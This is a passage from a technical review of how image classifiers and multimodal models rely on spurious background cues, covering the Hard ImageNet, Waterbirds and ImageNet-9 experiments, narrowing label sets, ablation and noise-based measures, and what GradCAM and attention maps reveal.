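| ConvNeXt-Base | 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

A random background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's score by 12 points when the centred object fills a quarter of the picture, and by 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. Moving the small object to the corner lowers the score by about 9 points if it keeps its own background. The other three networks (CoAtNet, Hiera and MViTv2) beat ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but scored between 1% and 3% on small objects in the corner of a random background, where ResNet-50 scored 6.8%.

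Shrinking a centred object from a quarter to a sixteenth of the picture lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 20 points even on the object's own background, presumably because detail disappears. So the 15.0% in the last column reflects both a small, blurred object and a misleading scene. Only the comparison along the row isolates the effect of the scene, and it does so imperfectly because the rectangular cut-outs include some of the original background.

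Scores also depend on which background replaces the original. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues took ten classes that networks recognise mostly by the object and put them on backgrounds from classes with very strong cues, such as bobsled and volleyball. With the object in the corner at its largest size, ConvNeXt-Base scored 17.0% and ResNet-50 scored 28.6%, the reverse of their order in the first version. Nine of the ten objects are dog breeds, so some of the errors may be confusions between breeds, but the same networks scored 79.8% and 78.6% when these objects were on their own backgrounds.

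ConvNeXt-Base did best overall on the first version. Fatima and colleagues credit its developers' use of methods such as cropping and blending to vary the training pictures, but their own comparison of two ResNet-50s gives some reason for doubt. A training recipe with more of this variation raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest objects in the corner of a random background. ConvNeXt-Base had also trained on the larger ImageNet-22k before its developers fine-tuned it to 1,000 labels, which may partly explain its result.

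Fine-tuning can shrink the gap substantially when the training pictures include exceptions to the cue. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of all 12 versions, and for small centred objects the accuracy drop from a random background shrank from 34 points to 8. The network kept its 1,000 labels, so the change came from the pictures and the extra training.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

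In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that methods that reduce reliance on a cue in one benchmark often fail to do so in others. This suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. In published results for 22 training methods, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and another image benchmark, NICO++, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, was the second worst on NICO++.

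They then trained the models again and tested the benchmarks against three criteria: ordinary training should give different accuracies for different groups, different methods should get different worst-group scores, and a benchmark should agree most with those that pose a similar problem.

Applying the last test requires a measure of how much a cue adds to the difficulty of a task. Bell and colleagues train one network normally and a second with more weight on pictures from small groups, and compute

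K = log (likelihood of the worst group's labels under the reweighted network / their likelihood under the ordinary network)

The likelihood is the probability a network gives to the correct labels of the worst test group. K is large if discouraging the shortcut raises this likelihood a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ may be hard mainly for reasons other than a spurious cue.

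As a check, they pasted the Waterbirds birds onto urban and rural scenes, and K was again 1.32. K fell when noise was added to the Waterbirds backgrounds and rose when it was added to the birds, as expected if networks use a cue more when the object is harder to see.

Waterbirds and CelebA passed all three tests. ImageNet-9's ordinary pictures failed all three because a normally trained network's accuracy hardly differed between the groups (a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds). This result doesn't undermine Xiao and colleagues' swapped-background test, which uses other versions of the pictures.

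Bell and colleagues also made a benchmark with almost no usable cue. The task was to tell animals from plants, and the groups depended on whether the species came from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not detect the region from the network's features, yet accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 6.47 points. A model can therefore have a low worst-group score without relying on the supposed cue, perhaps because one region's plants are harder to recognise.

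Differences within a single group can have the same effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods got notably lower worst-group scores when the mix of species changed within the minority group of Waterbirds, even though the group's label and background stayed the same. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which lower the score of any classifier that gets those birds right.

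Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a training method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the task. On six of the eight datasets in their trial, this worked better than choosing by the average over all benchmarks. They object to using CelebA at all, because its binary gender labels could reinforce harmful views. Their tests concern the ranking of methods, though, and two benchmarks can rank methods identically even if one overestimates every network's reliance on the cue.

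K also depends on the labels, because they determine how hard the objects are to tell apart and how useful the cue is. Shortening the label set therefore changes the test as well as the network.

### Class balance and model size

A network's worst-group score also depends on training choices not directly related to the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, it scored 6.7% on its worst group after one pass through the images and 60.0% after 300. The average scores were much closer, at 93.8% and 97.3%.

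LaBonte and colleagues studied two other choices. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.71 pictures of people without blond hair for every picture of someone with it. A developer can balance the classes by discarding pictures from the larger class, showing pictures from the smaller class more often, or giving errors on the smaller class more weight in the loss.

Discarding pictures from the larger class lowered the worst-group accuracy of fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 keeps only about 56 of the 184 pictures of landbirds on water, which are counterexamples (training pictures in which the cue and label don't go together as usual). On CelebA, the same step raised worst-group accuracy, because all the blond men are in the smaller class and stay in the training set.

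The other two methods did badly on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, and LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the few blond men, whose pictures were shown far more often or given far more weight. Stopping training at the right moment seemed to prevent much of the collapse. On Waterbirds, the best result, 81.1%, came from discarding landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then showing the waterbirds more often to balance the classes.

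Class balance also changes the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six ConvNeXt-V2 networks with between 3.4 million and 88 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points on the tasks where the networks could fit all their training pictures. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing the size made little difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy rose with size with or without suitable balancing.

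Narrowing often changes the balance between classes. Suppose every original class has the same number of images, and a developer merges a hundred dog breeds into "dog" but keeps "fish" unchanged. The dataset then has a hundred dog images for every fish image. Worst-group accuracy could change because of these new proportions, even if grass were just as good a cue as before.

### Comparing a long label set with a short one

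Suppose someone measures a network's accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds, first with 1,000 labels and then with 15, and finds that the gap has shrunk. The network may rely less on the background, but a lucky guess has also become more likely. To see how much this matters, imagine a network that recognises 90% of objects on their usual backgrounds and 60% on unusual ones, and otherwise picks a label at random. With n labels, its accuracy is the share it recognises plus 1/n of the rest:

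| Number of labels | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| 15 | 90.7% | 62.7% | 28.0 points |
| 2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |

The gap halves from the first row to the last, even though the background matters just as much in both. Subtracting 1/n from each accuracy and dividing by 1 − 1/n would recover the original 90% and 60%. But that correction assumes random guessing, and a network that follows a misleading cue doesn't guess at random. The ResNet-50 that got 6.7% on its worst Waterbirds group did far worse than the 50% expected by chance.

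Dropping easily confused classes can shrink the gap as well. Suppose a network correctly labels 80 of 100 huskies on snow and 60 of 100 on grass, and mislabels 15 of the huskies on snow and 25 of those on grass as "malamute". If the developer removes "malamute" and "husky" has the next-highest score for all 40 of those images, accuracy rises to 95% on snow and 85% on grass. The gap falls from 20 points to 10 without any change to the network.

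The choice of classes affects measured reliance even if chance and confusion don't. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy in each class depended on the usual spurious cues, and found that the results were strongly correlated between models (0.69 for an average pair). Some classes are therefore prone to shortcuts in most models. Moayeri and colleagues' 15 classes have particularly strong cues, so reliance could appear to rise just because an average over 1,000 classes before narrowing is compared with an average over those 15 afterwards.

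A fair comparison uses the same test pictures before and after the labels are narrowed, all from classes in both label sets. It also uses only the original network's scores for the 15 remaining classes, so that both networks have the same possible answers. If narrowing only means ignoring outputs, the two sets of scores are then identical and the apparent change disappears. Any difference after retraining reflects changes in the weights.

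Each test picture should also have a second version in which the cue is edited and the object is unchanged. The researcher can then compute f(o, c) − f(o, c′) for every picture, and the second bracket is zero because both versions show the same object. Pairs also reveal changes that cancel out in an average. If editing the snow turns 12 correct answers into errors and 10 errors into correct answers, accuracy on 100 pictures changes by only two points, but the edit has changed at least 22 predictions.

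Cutting and filling an image leaves marks that may lower accuracy whatever the cue, so a second edit should replace the snow with different snow, as Xiao and colleagues did when they pasted objects onto other backgrounds from the same class. Replacing the snow with a volleyball court can make a network more likely to predict "volleyball", but only if that label is among the choices. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background by cutting out each object with a segmentation model, and accuracy on Waterbirds came close to 100%. However, one of their methods for choosing which cut-out to classify uses the correct label, so its scores are higher than a user could expect.

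Probabilities near 100% can hide a large effect. Suppose editing the snow lowers the probability of "ski" by only 1.9 points, from 99.9% to 98%. With two classes, the difference between their scores then falls from 6.9 to 3.9. Score differences, however, can exaggerate an effect, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles the measured effect of the snow without changing any label. It is therefore safer to report both the change in scores and the number of labels that change.

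Even with these controls, the narrowed network has had extra training that the original hasn't. To test whether the shorter label set reduced reliance on snow, a researcher can retrain a second copy of the original in the same way on all 1,000 classes, with the same number of pictures per class and enough steps for each picture to appear as often as in the narrowed network's training. If reliance on snow falls by the same amount in both copies, the extra training is probably the cause.

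## Hard ImageNet: the same networks with 1,000 labels and with 15

*Hard ImageNet* comes close to this kind of comparison. Moayeri and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer of about the same size, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They then trained a new 15-way head on each network's fixed encoder and tested again on the same pictures. But they aimed to show that some classes lead networks to use shortcuts, and they didn't restrict the original networks' scores to the 15 classes, which a study of narrowing the label set would need to do.

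### The 15 classes

Hard ImageNet's 15 classes come from a larger labelling effort. Singla and colleagues took the five features that contribute most to each ImageNet class's score and had workers vote on whether each feature was core or spurious. The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious. All five features were spurious in 15 classes: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. For dog sled, two of the features respond to trees, two to dogs and one to dogs in snow.

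This rule depends on five features of a single network, and a sixth might have responded to the sled. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input, and Singla and colleagues found that such training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. A network without this training may therefore use more of the object in these classes than the votes suggest.

The choice has some independent support. Fatima and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-Base on their filled-in backgrounds with no object pasted back, and they highlighted snorkel and volleyball among the classes with high accuracy.

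Moayeri and colleagues paid workers to outline the objects in 19,097 training pictures and 750 test pictures. Each test picture got five separate outlines, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of them include it. The objects are smaller and further from the centre than usual, which probably encourages networks to use the surroundings. Fatima and colleagues found the same tendency across ImageNet, though only as a weak correlation.

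The position of the objects also affects the test. Researchers normally resize an ImageNet test picture and keep only the centre, which in *Hard ImageNet* sometimes cuts the object out completely. If the test used this crop, some of the "intact" pictures reached the network without the object, so removing it couldn't change the prediction.

For comparison, Moayeri and colleagues needed pictures of ordinary objects with similar outlines, so they used RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, had introduced the dataset. It combines 20 ImageNet classes in pairs to make ten categories, such as bird, car, dog and ship.

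### Three ways to compare the object with its surroundings

The first measure is accuracy after ablation, which here means removing the object from the picture. Moayeri and colleagues painted the object's pixels grey, painted its whole bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it) grey, or covered the box with a patch copied from next to it. If the network still classifies the picture correctly, it must be using something else in the picture.

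Ablation removes the object and leaves the cue in place, so it tests whether the surroundings are enough for the label. This isn't quite reliance as defined earlier, because a network may be able to use the surroundings without needing them. For example, a network that recognises skis equally well from their shape or from snow will output "ski" when the skis are missing, but it will also recognise skis on grass.

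The second measure, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), adds random noise to the object in one test and to the background in another. If a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is the average of the two, then

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with this average can have, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. It is negative if noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does. For example, if accuracy is 80% with noise on the skis and 70% with noise on everything else, the average is 75%. The largest possible gap is 50 points (100% and 50%), so RFS is −10 / 50, or −0.2.

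The result depends on how the noise is divided between the object and the background. Applying equally strong noise to every pixel puts far more total noise on an ice rink than on a puck. Moayeri and colleagues also ran a version with equal total noise on the object and the background. This has the opposite bias, because it concentrates the noise on a small object.

The third measure uses GradCAM, the saliency method described earlier. Moayeri and colleagues kept the part of each saliency map above a threshold of 0.5 and computed its overlap with the object's outline:

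overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Overlap tends to be low for small objects. If a puck fills 2% of the picture and the salient region fills 10%, the overlap is only 20% even when the region contains the whole puck. In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues found that average overlap was similar for networks whose RFS differed widely, so overlap and RFS can't be measuring the same thing.

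### Results with 1,000 labels

Moayeri and colleagues report that, with all 1,000 labels, DeiT still gave the missing object's label more than half the time after each kind of ablation. That was several times the rate for the 20 RIVAL10 classes. Random guessing would give the right label only 0.1% of the time, so it explains almost none of this result.

Four other networks with all 1,000 labels showed the same contrast:

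| Network | Hard ImageNet, intact | Object greyed out | Box greyed out | Box tiled over | RIVAL10 classes, intact | RIVAL10 classes, object greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 87.0% | 30.1% |
| ConViT | 79.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 21.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 78.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% | 76.7% | 6.9% |

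On the 15 *Hard ImageNet* classes, VGG-16 correctly classifies about 72% of the intact pictures and 47% of those with the object greyed out. On the RIVAL10 classes, its accuracy falls from 77% to 7%. So even with all 1,000 labels, the surroundings were often enough to identify the 15 classes. RFS was also negative for all four networks on *Hard ImageNet*, from −0.01 for Swin to −0.53 for VGG-16, and positive for all four on the RIVAL10 classes.

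### Results with 15 labels

After head-only fine-tuning to 15 labels, DeiT classified 96.79% of the intact pictures correctly and 84.22% of those with the object greyed out. ResNet-50 scored 94.25% and 75.94%. A random guess is now right 1 time in 15, or 6.7%, so a fairer figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

share kept = (accuracy without the object − 1/15) / (accuracy with it − 1/15)

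This is 86% for DeiT and 79% for ResNet-50. Greying out the whole box, which also hides the outline, leaves 82% and 72%. At the weaker of two per-pixel noise levels, RFS was −0.19 for DeiT and −0.18 for ResNet-50. The GradCAM overlaps were 20.9% and 18.4%.

These networks still used the surroundings. With the box greyed out, DeiT was 80.48% accurate and ResNet-50 was 69.39% accurate, whereas networks that ignored the surroundings would have scored around chance. Even if some objects lay outside the crop, the networks would have had to use the surroundings to label those images correctly.

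The negative RFS is weaker evidence because it comes from the version of the test that adds more total noise to large backgrounds. When the total amounts were equal and the noise was weak, the fine-tuned networks had about the same RFS on *Hard ImageNet* as on RIVAL10.

### Whether reliance rose

DeiT's accuracy without the object rose from "over 50%" with 1,000 labels to 84% with 15, but much of the rise could come from the shorter list of answers rather than from greater dependence on context. Given a snowy slope with no skis, a network with 1,000 labels can output "valley". A network with 15 has no output for "none of these" and has to choose between labels such as "ski", "snorkel" and "patio", so "ski" is the sensible choice even for somebody who can see that the skis are missing.

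Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original DeiT labels 55 of 100 greyed-out pictures correctly. On another 30, one of the 985 discarded classes scores highest, but the right class scores highest among the remaining 15. Ignoring the discarded classes would then raise accuracy from 55% to 85% without any training. Nobody can tell how much of the actual rise comes from this effect without the original networks' accuracy when restricted to the 15 classes. Moayeri and colleagues give even the 1,000-label results for DeiT and ResNet-50 only in charts.

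Moayeri and colleagues also looked at the average probability of the missing object's class, in case the networks were still predicting it but with much less confidence. The contrast with RIVAL10 was the same. But using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because removing 985 labels raises the probabilities of the other 15 anyway.

The comparison also changed only the head and its list of rival classes. The encoder was fixed, so DeiT's attention weights and feature vectors stayed the same. The pictures came from ImageNet, so skis appeared on snow as often as they had in the original training. Removing rivals can make a cue more useful, as the arithmetic of dog sleds and huskies showed. The result could have been different if the encoder had been free to change, or if the new pictures had included more skis on grass.

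Moayeri and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a network can still identify most pictures from their surroundings after its labels are reduced from 1,000 to 15. But the experiment can't show whether the network depends on those surroundings more or less than before.

### Training the head to ignore the background

Moayeri and colleagues then tried two ways of training the 15-way head to rely less on spurious cues. The first was core risk minimisation, a method from Singla and colleagues. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Core risk minimisation minimises it on pictures with noise everywhere except on the object:

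minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y)

Here x is the picture, y its label, f the network and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The mask c is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, z is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the object itself gets no noise. In practice, they added noise to half the pictures and also penalized how strongly the background pixels influence the output. Singla and colleagues had used these two steps to train networks on all 1,000 classes, which raised accuracy on pictures with noise around the object by 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy.

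The second method, deep feature reweighting, trains the head on pictures in which the cue is present and absent equally often. For each class, Moayeri and colleagues ranked the training pictures by how strongly they activated the five spurious features, and took the top 100 and the bottom 100. They report these results for the 15-way networks:

| Network and training | Intact | Object greyed out | Box greyed out | Box tiled over | RFS, weaker noise | RFS, stronger noise | GradCAM overlap |
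|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ordinary | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% | −0.19 | −0.35 | 20.90% |
| DeiT, background noise | 96.39% | 81.02% | 78.74% | 80.75% | 0.02 | −0.19 | 21.57% |
| DeiT, balanced pictures | 96.66% | 81.28% | 77.01% | 77.94% | −0.20 | −0.33 | 21.63% |
| DeiT, both | 96.52% | 82.35% | 77.01% | 77.81% | −0.10 | −0.29 | 21.99% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% | −0.18 | −0.27 | 18.44% |
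| ResNet-50, background noise | 92.91% | 76.20% | 69.12% | 68.32% | −0.08 | −0.27 | 20.43% |
| ResNet-50, balanced pictures | 94.39% | 73.53% | 67.51% | 66.71% | −0.27 | −0.35 | 18.39% |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.31% | 72.59% | 63.64% | 63.90% | −0.23 | −0.31 | 20.35% |

Lower is better in the three ablation columns, and higher is better in the others.

Moayeri and colleagues write that the two methods improve results on all their measures. This is nearly true for DeiT. Training on balanced pictures lowers its accuracy by about three points on each kind of ablated picture and hardly changes its accuracy on intact pictures. But the same training makes ResNet-50's RFS clearly worse, from −0.18 to −0.27 with the weaker noise and from −0.27 to −0.35 with the stronger. Training with background noise makes ResNet-50 slightly more accurate on two of the three kinds of ablated picture.

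Using both methods on ResNet-50 gives the largest drop in accuracy with the object greyed out, more than three points, but most of this drop is a general loss of accuracy. Accuracy on intact pictures falls by almost three points, and the share of above-chance accuracy that survives greying out the object only goes from 79% to 78%. With the box greyed out, the share falls from 72% to 67%, a more convincing improvement.

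The differences are also small for this test set, where one percentage point is seven or eight pictures, and the results have no error margins. Each method also tends to look best on the test that most resembles it. For example, core risk minimisation trains the head on noisy backgrounds and RFS tests it on noisy backgrounds, so an improvement could mean that the network relies less on the surroundings, or only that it has got used to noise. I would put more weight on the modest fall in DeiT's ablation scores after balanced training, because that training used neither grey patches nor noise.

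### What a grey patch gives away

Neuhaus and colleagues raise two objections to masking the object. A grey patch in the shape of a pair of skis still looks a lot like a pair of skis, and masking the object's whole bounding box can cover an unrealistic amount of the picture. Their photographs show the cue without the object, which avoids both problems.

The network may also respond to the unusual look of the grey patch rather than to the absence of what it covers. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem, known as missingness bias, in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer can avoid the grey fill because it accepts a picture with some of its patches left out. Kang and colleagues leave out one of a picture's 196 patches at a time, record how far the probability of the correct label falls, and compare the patches inside the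 object's box with those outside it. But if snow covers half the picture, leaving out one patch of it may change that probability very little, even when the network depends heavily on snow.

To see how much the outline matters on *Hard ImageNet*, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* trained separate 15-way classifiers on different parts of the pictures. All started from the same ConvNeXt V2-Base network, already trained on ImageNet. The study also added two test sets, one with 226 pictures of objects in unusual places, such as a volleyball on snow, and one with 99 pictures on nearly uniform backgrounds. Using Moayeri and colleagues' outlines, the classifiers scored:

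| What the classifier saw, in training and testing | Original test set | Unusual backgrounds | Nearly uniform backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.3% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Rectangular crop around the object | 97.6% | 87.1% | 94.6% |
| Object only | 95.4% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Background, with the object's outline visible | 95.0% | 78.9% | 67.9% |
| Background, with the object's whole box hidden | 91.8% | 56.6% | 24.2% |

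On nearly uniform backgrounds, a classifier that is never given the object's pixels gets 67.9% right with the outline and 24.2% without it, so the outline evidently carries a lot of information. Sharper outlines raised the 67.9% to 73.9%, although the program that drew them was prompted with the correct label.

On the original test set, hiding the outline as well as the object makes much less difference, lowering accuracy from 95.0% to 91.8%. Shape leakage is therefore a serious objection to taking the greyed-out scores literally, but it can't account for the main finding that the surroundings are usually enough to identify the picture. These classifiers were trained on masked pictures, though, so their scores measure how much information the background contains, and an ordinary network might use less of it.

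The first row also shows roughly how well a narrowed network performs without the usual cue. With 15 labels and whole pictures, accuracy falls by 16 points on unusual backgrounds. But the classifier given only the object also loses 10 points, so the objects themselves are probably harder to recognise in the new pictures. That leaves around 6 points that may be due to the background. The network with its original 1,000 labels has no matching score, so these results can't show whether narrowing made the drop larger or smaller.

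### Context as evidence

*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* objects to calling all such correlations spurious, because the surroundings can help when an object is unclear. Singla and colleagues make a similar concession about photographs of lit matches, where the flame may be so bright that the matchstick is invisible. The flame is then good evidence that there is a matchstick. When nobody knows which pixels are core, their method allows the mask to be set to 1 everywhere, which turns it back into ordinary training.

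The *Hard ImageNet* results partly support the objection. The crop and background classifiers combined scored 98.5% on the original test set, better than either alone. On unusual backgrounds, the combination scored 89.6%, against 87.1% for the crop classifier and 81.3% for the whole-picture classifier. But this background classifier could see the object's outline, so some of the gain may come from the shape it revealed. On nearly uniform backgrounds, where the surroundings contain little information, the combination did worse than the crop classifier alone (90.3% against 94.6%).

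The same study tested SigLIP2, a large model that matches pictures with text, by having it choose among the 15 class names without any training on *Hard ImageNet*. It scored 95.3% on the original test set and 96.2% on unusual backgrounds, so unusual backgrounds don't seem to hurt its accuracy. When the object was removed along its outline, the model still chose the right name for 93.5% of the original pictures. SigLIP2 therefore seems able to use the context when the object is missing without needing it when the object is there, although the ablation measure alone would make it look extremely dependent on context.

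This is the clearest reason not to treat accuracy after ablation as a measure of reliance. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt beat SigLIP2 by two points on the original pictures but lost to it by 15 points on the unusual ones. SigLIP2 is a different model with far more varied training, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. Training a model to match pictures with text doesn't guarantee the same result either, since CLIP-B, a smaller and older model of this type, fell from 86.5% to 77.7%.

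### Models that can answer "no"

More recently, *SpurLens* used *Hard ImageNet* to test five multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. It asked each model whether a given object was in the picture. For each class, it compared the 50 pictures where a cue was most evident with the 50 where it was least so. Llama-3.2 recognised the object in 93.1% of the first group and 78.1% of the second, and GPT-4o-mini in 95.0% and 82.4%. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap, at 99.3% and 93.4%. The method tries up to 32 candidate cues per class and keeps the one with the largest gap, so these figures describe the worst cue it found, not a typical one.

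A yes-or-no question also deals with the missing "none of these" option. *SpurLens* removed the patches containing the object from the pictures, with no grey fill, and asked again whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL still answered yes for 50.2% of the pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak ones. Llama-3.2 did so for 31.5% and 20.4%. For entirely black pictures, the rates were only 6.6% for Qwen2-VL and 4.9% for Llama-3.2. Removing patches still leaves a hole roughly the shape of the object, which may partly explain the high rates even with weak cues. But the difference between strong and weak cues suggests that the surroundings also matter when a model can answer no.

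*SpurLens* instructed three of the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, and in another trial named the strongest cue for them, but a gap remained in every case. The study's yes-or-no classifiers, which have no language part, had an average gap of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's, so language can't be the only source of the dependence on spurious cues.

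## What attention and saliency maps show about reliance

Editing the snow out of hundreds of photographs takes work, so developers often look at an attention map or a saliency map instead. If the map highlights the slope for the old network and the skis for the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned network seems to have stopped relying on snow. The two kinds of map are calculated differently, so whether this conclusion is justified depends partly on which kind was used.

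### Computing the two kinds of map

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, cuts a picture into 196 patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and which passes the final result to the classifier's head. Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which are separate from the classifier's head and work side by side. An attention head computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. In the standard formula, which Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, token i gives token j the weight

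a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), summed over every token m

where d is the length of a query. The weights that one token gives add up to 1. For token i, the attention head then outputs the sum of all the values multiplied by their weights:

output_i = Σ a_ij v_j, summed over every token j

An attention map usually shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches. It leaves out the values, which also affect the output. Suppose each value is a single number, and a snow patch has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while a ski patch has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The snow patch adds 0.09 to the output and the ski patch adds 0.5, though the map highlights the snow. The map also doesn't depend on a class score, so it is the same for "ski" as for "snorkel".

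GradCAM, the saliency method used on *Hard ImageNet*, starts from the score of a chosen class. Let A_k(u, v) be the response of feature k at position (u, v) in the last layer that slides filters across the image. GradCAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each response, which is how fast the score rises as that response rises. It averages the gradient over all positions to get a weight α_k for each feature, and computes

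map(u, v) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(u, v)), summed over every feature k

The software then stretches the map to the size of the picture and usually rescales it so that the brightest point is 1.

In a ResNet-50, the values in this map would add up to the class score minus its constant b if GradCAM kept the negative ones. This is because the network averages each feature over all N positions and the head multiplies the average by a weight w_k, so the gradient is w_k / N at every position. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that such a map only rearranges the evidence in the score and isn't an independent check on it.

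The weights w_k belong to the head, so a new head can change the map completely. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced a trained head with a random one, the new maps were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (mean correlation 0.03 for a DenseNet-121).

The exact relation doesn't hold for every network. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) warns that GradCAM can highlight incorrect locations in networks that end in more than one fully connected layer, such as VGG-16. Vision transformers have no such filter responses, so a researcher has to choose other numbers to use as A. Wall and colleagues describe six candidates within a single layer, including the tokens before attention mixes them and the attention weights. They reviewed 175 papers that applied GradCAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and most didn't fully explain how they had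 adapted it. Two papers that report "GradCAM" for a transformer may therefore have computed different quantities.

### From a map that moved to a shortcut that is gone

To conclude from a pair of maps that fine-tuning has removed a shortcut, one has to accept several claims:

- The old map highlighted the snow because the old network relied on the snow.
- The map moved because the network now uses the picture differently, so another reasonable kind of map would have moved in the same way.
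- The new network doesn't rely on anything that its map leaves dark.

Even an exact GradCAM map can violate the last of these. In an invented example, the snow adds 3 points to the ski score and the skis add 2. After fine-tuning, the snow still adds 3 and the skis add 7. If the two regions are the same size and each map is scaled to a maximum brightness of 1, the snow falls from 1 to 0.43 while the skis rise from 0.67 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, as in the *Hard ImageNet* overlap scores, the snow disappears from the map. Removing the snow would still lower the ski score by 3 points, although the skis' larger contribution may make the label less likely to change.

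A cue can also make a class more probable by lowering a rival class's score. If snow adds nothing to the score for "ski" but lowers the score for "snorkel" by 3, it makes "ski" more probable, because softmax depends on the difference between the scores. The GradCAM map for "ski" does not highlight the snow, however. This matters after narrowing because a new head can learn to separate a few classes by lowering the scores of the wrong ones.

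### How fine-tuning changes attention in CLIP

Attention does move during fine-tuning, at least in CLIP. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, measured how widely the class token spreads its attention over the patches, using entropy:

H = −Σ a_j log a_j, summed over every patch j

H is 0 when all the attention is on one patch and 3.89 when it is spread evenly over the 49 patches of the model that Xia used. Going from an even spread over 49 patches to one over 40 would lower H by about 5%, so changes of a few percent aren't negligible.

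Xia compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small corrections to some of them. The 80 runs covered two tasks, EuroSAT (land use in satellite pictures) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (pet breeds), at four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 1.83% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 3.99% at the highest. LoRA raised it at every rate, by 0.68% to 1.50%. On Pets, full fine-tuning lowered entropy at every rate, by up to 3.63%, while LoRA hardly changed it at the lowest rate and lowered it by 0.75% at the highest. These figures are averages over layers, and the changes near the end of the network were much larger. In the last layer at the highest learning rate, entropy fell by 20.29% with full fine-tuning and 11.53% with LoRA.

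A follow-up, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), examined why attention broadens in some runs and narrows in others. Xia split the change into contributions from layers 1 to 6 and layers 7 to 12. In all 84 runs on EuroSAT and Pets, which covered two versions of CLIP, the late layers' contribution had the same sign as the total change. For the version with 32-pixel patches, the early layers' contribution had the same sign as the total in only 27 of 48 runs, close to the half expected by chance.

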